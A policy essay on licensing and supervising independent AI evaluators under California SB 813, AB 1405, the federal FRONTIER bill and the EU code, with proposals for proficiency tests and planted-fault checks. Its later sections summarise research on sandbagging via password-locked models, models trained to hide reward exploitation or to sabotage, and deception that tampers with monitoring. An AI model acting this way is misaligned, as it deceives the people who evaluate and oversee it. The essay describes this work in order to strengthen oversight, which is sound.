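SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. The first approvals may come after that. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks, measurements and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it examines. That company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

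The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must take account of six kinds of fault:

1. failing to follow appropriate standards
2. misrepresenting something important in its application, reports or disclosures
3. having conflicts of interest that impair its independence
4. keeping inadequate records
5. behaving in a way that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
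6. lapses in cybersecurity.

Irregular's open internet connection could have counted under the last of these, and perhaps under the fifth.

Each year an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a report that summarises its methods and any changes to its governance, funding or the details in its application. The first report must come at least 12 months after approval. These reports describe the evaluator, so they may not show lawmakers whether its findings were right.

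No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible. An audit under a standard identified through the law does give a developer a small legal benefit, because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This benefit is much smaller than the partial protection from lawsuits in Fathom's original proposal, and it may not persuade a company to pay for an optional audit.

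The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on 1 July, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have gone further towards common standards. That version would have set up a seven-member commission drawn from business, academia, civil society, labour and state bodies. The commission would have published a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded it, and reviewed both at least once a year. Outside experts could have submitted their own advanced standards.

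The signed law creates no commission and doesn't require anyone to write either standard. The agency will identify existing standards and consider them when it sets its criteria. It will have help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but they work for companies that have an interest in who gets approved to examine them.

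AB 1405 sets weaker requirements but covers more auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Anyone can report misconduct through the register, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors may not punish employees who report wrongdoing.

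The conflict rules bar auditors from taking on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also forbid auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version extended that ban to the 12 months after the audit, which would have better addressed the conflict of interest of evaluators who hope to work for a company they are examining.

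It is unclear how much frontier testing the register will cover. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. That definition fits an auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its published safety framework, but it does not fit well with a team measuring whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If the same definition governs registration, such a team might not need to register.

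Illinois instead places a duty on developers. Its SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, a year before California must have its register open.

### The FRONTIER bill

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, would require outside checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

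The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two levels of checking. A "large" developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would have to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, but wouldn't need a licence.

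A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. It is supposed to catch a weak framework, which a company could follow faithfully and still pass the annual audit.

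A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and check repairs, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are acceptably safe.

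Both findings could be hard to make. METR relies on developers for access, and Accenture helps businesses adopt AI. Whether either counts as independent of the industry depends on regulations that nobody has written. A very strict definition of independence might exclude every evaluator that developers pay, even though the bill requires developers to hire evaluators.

Once licensed, an IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't revise the final wording before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended repairs, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new information led the IVO to reverse an earlier conclusion that a developer's safeguards were acceptable, it would have to report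 the reversal within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend or restrict the model.

An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but remains fully responsible for the report. That would open the work to small specialist groups, but it could also recreate the Irregular problem across several licensed IVOs. If three IVOs sent their hacking tests to the same small company, all three would depend on one test environment. The licence plans would name the subcontractors, so the Under Secretary could spot this by comparing the plans.

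### How an evaluator would lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the evaluator lost its independence, if its plan proved misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

An evaluator also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. A competent evaluator has no defence even if nobody could have found the problem. If an evaluator clears 20 models, and each independently has a 2% chance of failing later despite good work, the evaluator has about a 33% chance of losing its licence through bad luck.

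This rule would counter the pressure to underreport that comes from evaluators' dependence on developers, because an evaluator that fears losing its licence has reason to report every weakness it can think of. Some of that caution would be welcome, but readers can miss the two weaknesses that matter in a report that lists 200 possible ones.

The main penalty for an evaluator would be losing its licence. The fines of up to $1 million per violation per day in this part of the bill apply to developers. Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, lawsuits over one disaster could bankrupt a small non-profit, and few would apply for a licence. But immunity means careless evaluators have little to fear from the courts, so the scheme relies on officials being willing to revoke licences.

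Revoking an evaluator's licence could be difficult when several developers share that evaluator. They would all have to find a replacement at once, and the bill provides no grace period, though the Under Secretary could add one by regulation. An official may tolerate poor work rather than leave four companies without a lawful evaluator.

### When the duty would begin

Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids the mistake made with European medical devices, where deadlines approached before enough certifiers had approval. But a single license would start the year for every very large developer. If that first IVO had room for only one client, all the other developers could reach the deadline with nobody to hire. A year without an IVO could cost a company up to $365 million in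 fines.

If the Under Secretary instead set the standard so high that nobody got a licence, the duty would never begin. Developers that wanted to avoid examination would therefore have reason to lobby for very strict entry requirements.

The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs have licences, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. The reports would give early warning of a shortage, but they wouldn't change the start date. Congress could make the provision safer by tying the duty to total capacity, for example by delaying it until licensed evaluators had room for every company it covered.

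### Prospects in Congress

The House referred the bill to two committees, where it remained in early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits, which would threaten a law like Illinois's. The next version will probably differ. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*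 (2026).

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form AI legislation will take. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, although a Republican president makes their scope and timing uncertain.

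Some lawmakers don't want private evaluators to have the main role. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models before release for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The NSA has the clearances, but it may be short of testers too. Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

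### Europe and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on developers to pick suitable evaluators. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators who have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security.

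The code has two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is a realistic response to the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to search hard. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts, whom the developer doesn't choose, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

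The White House accord's pledge to use an independent auditor or evaluator is even looser because it is voluntary, so a company can pick a weak one without breaking the law.

### What each scheme approves

| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | Methods or common tests | Review of the evaluator | Who pays | What ends approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Government Operations Agency | The evaluator's own methods | Yearly report by the evaluator | The company may pay market rates, whatever the result | Any of six kinds of fault may lead to suspension or removal |
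| AB 1405, California | The same agency registers auditors | Neither | Investigation of alleged violations | Auditors pay a yearly registration fee, and conflict rules limit their ties to clients | Breaking the law's rules |
| FRONTIER bill, licensed IVOs | Under Secretary of Commerce | The evaluator's own methods, within minimum requirements | No fixed interval, but officials can order extra assessments | The developer hires the IVO, and regulations would set rules on funding | Obsolete methods, a failed model, lost independence and other grounds |
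| FRONTIER bill, annual audits | Nobody, the developer chooses | Generally accepted auditing methods | None | The developer, whatever the result | There is no licence to lose |
| EU code of practice | Nobody, the developer applies the code's criteria | Neither | None | No set rule | There is no approval to lose |

None of the five approves a common set of tests. The two that examine an evaluator's technical methods, SB 813 and the FRONTIER licence, let each applicant propose its own.

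This suits AI well in one respect, because evaluators can replace leaked or outdated tests quickly and look for the same danger in different ways.

But approving methods separately doesn't make results comparable. Suppose one IVO tests models' hacking ability on a network of 12 machines and another uses a network of 50, and the Under Secretary finds both plans adequate. If one developer's model passes the first test and another's fails the second, the public can't tell whether the first model is safer or only had an easier test.

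The federal bill's definition of acceptable safety makes this worse. It requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits of $1 billion a year and could cause a $100 billion disaster. An evaluator that puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in 10,000 expects a yearly loss of $10 million and approves the safeguards. Another that puts it at one in 50 expects a yearly loss of $2 billion and rejects them. Two careful evaluators could easily differ by that much, and nobody can measure such a probability well enough to show which is right.

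The Under Secretary could improve matters without changing the bill. It calls for regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, and these could require every IVO to run a small common test in the same way, in addition to using its own methods. California's agency has less obvious authority to require a common test, but it could make willingness to run one part of its criteria.

### Keeping to a plan that has to change

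An evaluator may need to change its methods after they are approved. Under the FRONTIER bill, it can lose its licence either for departing from its plan or for using obsolete methods. If the plan named a particular hacking test that later became obsolete, the evaluator could lose its licence for keeping the test or for dropping it. The bill addresses this by requiring the plan to also explain how the evaluator will keep its methods up to date, so a change made in that way would follow the plan.

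Laboratory accreditors handle a similar problem with a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits without asking first. The accreditor examines the changes later. An AI evaluator could likewise add new hacking tasks without prior approval, as long as it recorded the change and showed that known models still scored as expected. It would have to apply again to start testing for biological risk.

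California's law comes close to this by having evaluators disclose changes in their yearly reports, but a test can become obsolete within months. The agency could require notice of major changes within a few weeks, so that officials don't judge an evaluator by methods it has already abandoned.

### Is it too early to accredit anyone?

The California Chamber of Commerce objects that accreditation is premature without agreed standards. An accreditor can check a water laboratory's work because chemists agree on how to measure lead. If nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a model is dangerous, an official may approve an evaluator only because its application is well written. The public could then trust the evaluator too much because of its official title.

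Supporters of SB 813 want the standards and the evaluators to develop together. In the committee's analysis, McNerney argued that independent experts who can adapt as the technology changes should write the standards. The analysis also quotes Anthropic, which wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious what standards would work and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing system and learn from it. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory testing by a qualified third party for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the power to block releases.

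The Chamber is right that nobody can yet accredit AI evaluators the way they accredit laboratories. But most of the faults that could disqualify an evaluator in California have little to do with test standards. Officials can check whether an evaluator lied in its application, owns shares in a client, keeps proper records or leaves its servers open to attack, and whether its staff have ever tested a frontier model. These checks would keep out the least suitable applicants, though officials couldn't use them to distinguish a good evaluator from an excellent one.

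The objection is also weaker against a voluntary law. If California's criteria turn out to be poor, developers can ignore them while the agency revises them. The objection is more serious for the FRONTIER bill, which would compel companies to hire licensed evaluators and would require the Under Secretary to find each plan adequate "to ensure" acceptable safety. An honest official might conclude that no plan can ensure that yet. Officials could make a more modest finding, for example that the evaluator's methods are at least as good as the best in current use.

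### Strict or lenient entry

Strict licensing keeps out weak evaluators, but it also keeps out some good ones, and there are few to spare. Suppose eight good evaluators and four weak ones apply. A good evaluator misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and a weak one misses it 60% of the time. Each can do eight assessments a year, and developers need 60 in total. Every model is equally likely to be dangerous.

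A lenient regulator licenses all eight good evaluators and two weak ones. If they share the work evenly, they miss 28% of the dangerous abilities. A strict regulator licenses five good evaluators and no weak ones. They can assess only 40 of the 60 models, and they miss 20% of the dangerous abilities in those. If developers release the other 20 models unassessed, the overall share missed rises to about 47%.

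If the 20 models have to wait instead, the strict regulator does better, but a third of all releases are delayed. The right level of strictness therefore depends on what happens to a model that nobody has had time to assess. Neither the FRONTIER bill nor California's laws hold back a release until an evaluator has approved the model. Gottheimer's bill holds models back, but only until the government's deadline passes. Under rules like these, very strict standards for approving evaluators would mostly lead to more models being released without assessment.

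Lenient entry also has a weakness when developers choose their evaluators, because weak evaluators may be faster, cheaper and easier to please. In the example, the lenient regulator still does better than the strict one until weak evaluators do two-thirds of the work. They couldn't reach that share with eight assessments each, but a firm that does shallow work can expand quickly. The comparison also treats a missed danger as equally harmful whether or not anyone looked for it, but a false approval may be worse than no assessment because it makes customers and officials less careful.

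A regulator can be stricter where a mistake would hurt outsiders directly, such as when an evaluator runs hacking tests with a model's safeguards off. It can be more lenient with a new group that wants to test only honesty, on a model that is already public.

The regulator can also ask applicants to demonstrate their skills. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER bill requires applicants to test a model before being approved, although officials could add this to their rules. The regulator could give each applicant an open model that it had secretly trained to misbehave in certain situations, along with a hacking test that contained a deliberate fault. An applicant that found neither problem would not be ready to work alone. The exercise might take a week or two, and officials would learn more about an applicant's competence from it than from a description of methods. An evaluator that passed might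 still do worse work a year later, if its best people had left or it had taken on too many clients.

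## How can a supervisor tell when an approved evaluator's work gets worse?

A regulator approves an evaluator based on its staff, tools and workload at the time, all of which change. Suppose a regulator approves a twelve-person group to test models' hacking abilities, largely because two of its members are very good at eliciting them. A year later, an AI company has hired both. The group now serves five clients instead of two, and its harness still suits last year's models. The colleague who used to read every transcript now reads one in ten, having never found anything interesting in the others. Nobody chose to lower the standard, but the group would now miss things it found a year ago.

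Quality drift is a gradual change in how well or how strictly an evaluator carries out its tests. Periodic renewal of approval may be too slow to catch it. Laboratory accreditors can leave two years between assessments, which is longer than the math benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 took to go from nearly unsolved to saturated.

A supervisor (the regulator, accreditor or other body that watches approved evaluators) will learn more, and sooner, from an evaluator's work on cases to which the supervisor already knows the answer than from waiting for mistakes to appear in the evaluator's reports. Suppose an evaluator does ten assessments a year, and two of the models have a serious flaw. The evaluator misses 5% of such flaws at its best and 20% after its strongest staff leave. Its chance of catching both flaws in a year is about 90% before they leave and still 64% afterwards, so a clean year is weak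 evidence of sound work. Even five years of assessments would include only ten flaws, and the supervisor would have to hear about each missed one from somebody else.

### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, the supervisor sends the same item, such as a water sample with a known lead content, to several evaluators without telling them the right result. It then turns each result into a z score:

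z = (evaluator's result − reference value) ÷ accepted standard deviation

The reference value is the best available estimate of the right answer, and the accepted standard deviation is the typical error that the supervisor will tolerate. A score outside ±2 usually counts as a warning, and one outside ±3 as a signal to act. If a competent laboratory's errors are normally distributed with the accepted standard deviation, it will score outside ±2 by chance about 5% of the time and outside ±3 about 0.3% of the time.

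Nobody can look up an AI model's true score, but a supervisor could compare an evaluator's score on a saved open model with the average score of several strong teams. This would show whether the evaluator has installed the test properly. However, the average will be too low if all the teams overlook the same way of drawing out an ability.

A password-locked model is a better reference for elicitation. Its makers train it to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password, so they can measure its real ability and then give evaluators the model but not the password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models to imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They required each model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. Suppose a locked model scores 60 with the password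 and 40 without it, and the accepted standard deviation is 4 points. An evaluator that elicits a score of 57 has a z score of −0.75, while one that elicits 48 has a z score of −3 and would probably also understate a dangerous ability in a client's model.

Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform of their own accord. In their experiment, training on a single correct answer restored full performance. An evaluator allowed to train the model could therefore pass the test easily while an equally skilled one allowed only to prompt it fails, so all evaluators taking the test need the same access.

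The accepted standard deviation determines how strict the test is. If the supervisor sets it at 5 points because evaluators currently differ by about that much, an evaluator that scores models 9 points too low gets no warning, although an error of that size could easily let a dangerous model pass.

Gradual drift can also stay below the warning level for years. Suppose an evaluator's last four z scores are −1.2, −1.4, −1.1 and −1.5, each acceptable alone. If the errors were independent, the supervisor could add the scores and divide by the square root of four, which gives −2.6. The evaluator is almost certainly reporting results that are too low, and the supervisor should ask why before any single test produces an unacceptable score.

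### Planted faults

A proficiency test shows how well an evaluator measures. To check how carefully the evaluator looks for problems, a supervisor can plant faults in the material it works with, such as a scoring program that accepts failed attempts, a few transcripts in which a model sabotages its work, or a network connection that should be closed. The connection should lead only to a machine the supervisor controls, so that a model can't use it to attack anyone if the evaluator misses it.

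Suppose the supervisor plants ten equally difficult faults and fails any evaluator that misses two or more. This rule catches about 62% of evaluators that miss 20% of faults in the long run, and wrongly fails about 9% of those that miss only 5% of faults. A more lenient rule wrongly fails fewer good evaluators but catches fewer weak ones. Improving both figures requires planting more faults.

| Faults planted | Evaluator fails if it misses | Chance of failing if it usually misses 20% | Chance of failing if it usually misses 5% |
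|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two or more | 62% | 9% |
| 10 | Three or more | 32% | 1% |
| 40 | Five or more | 92% | 5% |

If one evaluator in ten has become careless, an evaluator that fails the first version of the test is slightly more likely to be a good one that was unlucky than a careless one. The supervisor should therefore test an evaluator again after a failure. Only about 0.7% of good evaluators would fail two independent rounds, compared with 39% of careless ones.

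The supervisor also has to include sound material in its tests and count false alarms, because an evaluator that reported everything as suspicious would never miss a fault.

### Experiments with hidden flaws

AI researchers already run exercises like this, called auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the first team taught a model to exploit known errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the hidden goal but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed.

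Later experiments produced very different success rates. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, ran a harder game in which two of five models were sandbagging. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's methods on models trained to sabotage the company. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) asked people to judge research records, some of which contained planted sabotage.

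| Experiment | Hidden flaw | Investigators and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A secret goal in one model | Several teams, one without the training data | Several found the goal, but the team without the data failed |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Sandbagging in two of five models | Three or four people with 160 person-hours, who could prompt the models and read their internal activity | One of five models classified correctly |
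| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same | 80 more person-hours, and permission to train the models | Two of five correct |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Sabotage in three of five models | One person with an AI agent | Five of five correct |
| *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage* | Sabotage in 12 of 22 transcripts | Human auditors, 104 readings in all | Flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 sound ones |

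Someone guessing at random in the sandbagging game would classify two or three of the five models correctly on average, so the investigators did worse than chance in both phases. In the first phase they missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. The designers had given the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. Treutlein and colleagues' investigator got everything right, but nobody had trained the saboteurs it examined to hide what they were doing. A team's score in such a game therefore depends at least as much on the designers' efforts as on the team's skill.

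False alarms would matter even more in practice. The auditors who read the research transcripts knew to expect sabotage in about half of them. If their detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same when only 1% of transcripts contained sabotage, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. This figure from the study is an illustration, since auditors who expected less sabotage might also flag less.

Auditing games could serve as proficiency tests for evaluators that look for hidden behaviour, but one game is far too few. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single team, counting an earlier practice game, are too few to estimate how often such methods work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for good statistics. Testing eight evaluators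 would also take about a year of one person's work if each spent 240 hours on a game, as Taylor and colleagues' investigators did, and building the models would add to that.

AI agents can play the same game as often as a researcher likes. Anthropic's agent solved the 2025 game 13% of the time, and 42% when researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They ran an agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It found 35.5% of the behaviours by ordinary chatting and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

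A supervisor could use such an agent to keep the tests about equally hard from year to year. The supervisor would train new flawed models, run the same agent on all of them, and pick those on which the agent succeeds about as often as it did on last year's. If an evaluator then found four flaws in ten, after finding seven the year before, a harder test would be a less likely explanation, though the drop could still be bad luck. The match would be imperfect because, as Anthropic notes, agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't. The 56 published models can't be used for secret tests, but Sheshadri and colleagues also released their training method, so a supervisor could make others.

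### Checking real work

A back-check like those in the Gujarat trial would find careless scoring and invented results, especially if the second team didn't know the first verdict. It would probably miss anything both teams are bad at noticing. The second team can rerun tasks only if the developer keeps the tested version of the model available. A supervisor could also ask for a second opinion on an evaluator's report, much like METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

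In an observed assessment, the supervisor sends an expert to sit with the evaluator's team while it works. An experienced observer can quickly tell whether people understand their tools, follow the procedure and investigate odd results. But people take more care when someone is watching, so observation is better at detecting lost skill than careless habits.

Supervisors can also compare old reports with later incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a supervisor could have collected every outside report on the models involved and checked whether the evaluators had looked for such behaviour. This method uses real failures, but only those that are discovered, and even careful evaluators sometimes clear a model that later does harm. Evaluators would be easier to judge if they gave probabilities. If an evaluator says in 20 separate cases that a model has a 5% chance of causing a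 certain kind of incident, an incident should occur in about one of them. If incidents occur in five, the evaluator probably underestimated the risk.

### What inspectors found at audit firms

File inspections have a long record in financial auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms every year if they have 100 or more such clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits, read part of each file, and record a serious deficiency if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The client's accounts may still be right, but inspectors often can't tell because they see only what the auditor kept and what the client published.

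Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 12% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2020. The rate rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Smaller firms did much worse. BDO's rate was 86% in 2023 and still 34% in 2025. The PCAOB expected a rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. All these auditors were registered with the PCAOB and worked to detailed written standards, which AI evaluators don't have.

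The recent improvement is harder to interpret. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, with 64 audits inspected each time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the big firms had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that the supervisor may have become lenient, since the government has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. It describes this as speculation, because firms can challenge a draft report in private and the law keeps the exchange secret.

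The mix of files inspected may also have changed. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows that inspectors chose 48 of the 64 inspected audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four. The board warns that its results may not be comparable from year to year. None of the 12 random audits had a serious deficiency, but a sample of 12 would contain none 28% of the time even if a tenth of Deloitte's audits were seriously deficient.

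A supervisor of AI evaluators would have far less evidence. If an evaluator did ten assessments a year, and three were deficient one year and none the next, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing that pattern even if the quality of its work hadn't changed. The supervisor would therefore have to read all or part of every file, and ask the same questions each year so that it could combine the results. It should also publish its findings promptly. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix them, but an AI developer could release several models in that time without its customers knowing that its evaluator had a problem.

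### The breast implants that passed eight visits

An inspector who relies on files can miss deliberate fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

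A German patient sued the certifier, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the rules at the time, certifiers had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine the implants or check business records, although they had to act if they had evidence of a problem. The EU's Regulation 2017/745 now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

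Unannounced visits would also suit AI evaluators, though they would need to be much more frequent. A visitor could check whether the test machines are cut off from the internet that day and whether anyone is reading the transcripts. A short visit wouldn't show whether the staff can elicit a model's full ability. If the evaluator works inside a developer's offices, the visitor may also need the developer's permission to enter.

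The supervisor can also check the evaluator's report against a record that the evaluator doesn't control, such as the developer's usage logs. If a report describes 40 attempts of 10 million tokens each, the logs should show about 400 million tokens. A much lower figure would mean that the evaluator had stopped early or never made some of the attempts.

### Evaluators that prepare for the checks

An evaluator that knows a check is coming will put its best people on it. Some of this preparation has lasting benefits, such as repairs to the harness before a proficiency test. But if the extra care ends with the check, the supervisor has measured the evaluator's best work and learned little about its routine work.

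The supervisor has to disguise the check to see how the evaluator ordinarily works. A developer could submit the supervisor's flawed model under a normal project name and deadline. But this would take the evaluator's staff away from real models for weeks, and they might recognise the artificial flaw or hear about the check from the developer. Adding a few doctored transcripts to the thousands in a real assessment would take much less of their time. The supervisor would have to reveal the doctored transcripts before the evaluator published its report, so that they didn't distort the findings.

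Supervisors can compare an evaluator's results on announced and unannounced checks of similar difficulty to see whether its staff lack skill or aren't using it. If the evaluator regularly finds nine faults in ten when it expects a check but only five in ten when it doesn't, its staff have the skill but aren't using it, and it needs a lighter workload or stricter management. An evaluator that finds five in ten both times needs training or more capable staff.

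### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than government salaries to attract technical staff, but the government would have final approval of its standards. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or revoke their credentials. One suggested way to inspect an audit is to have a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. Another check is whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

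The overseer would judge work against four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Black-box, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
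| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box, with staff interviews and detailed safety documents | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
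| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, at a similar or higher cost | Full access, including hardware, for several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

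The levels would help a supervisor decide what counts as a failure. Overlooking a carefully hidden training run is a failure at AAL-3 but not at AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An auditor short of time may also skip the interviews, accept the developer's own test results and still call its work AAL-2. An inspector could catch this by checking the file for the interviews and repeated tests that AAL-2 requires.

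The overseer needs unredacted reports to inspect files properly. Brundage and colleagues specify these at AAL-3, but they would be just as useful at the two lower levels, the only ones Brundage and colleagues considered feasible.

They also worry that a government or the industry could capture the overseer. They suggest a board with many members from outside AI and auditing, funding from varied sources, and letting several governments help appoint and remove board members. The PCAOB shows the risk of relying on a single government, which was recently able to replace almost the whole board. But governments may take years to agree on a shared body, and each may hesitate to let it decide who can work in its country. A national regulator could start sooner with a small inspection team, because it would have perhaps a dozen evaluators to watch.

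### Responding in steps

Many bad results will come from bad luck or minor lapses, so a supervisor needs responses short of withdrawing approval. The laws and bills discussed earlier set the grounds for suspension or removal, but officials could use milder measures first:

1. Correction. After a z score between 2 and 3 or a failed round of planted faults, the evaluator finds the cause, repairs it and takes a fresh test within, say, a month.
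2. Closer supervision. If the problem comes back, the supervisor checks every quarter instead of every year and has somebody else reread part of each assessment.
3. Limited scope. An evaluator that has lost its hacking experts stops testing hacking but continues to test honesty.
4. Suspension. The evaluator takes on no new work until it passes a full set of checks.

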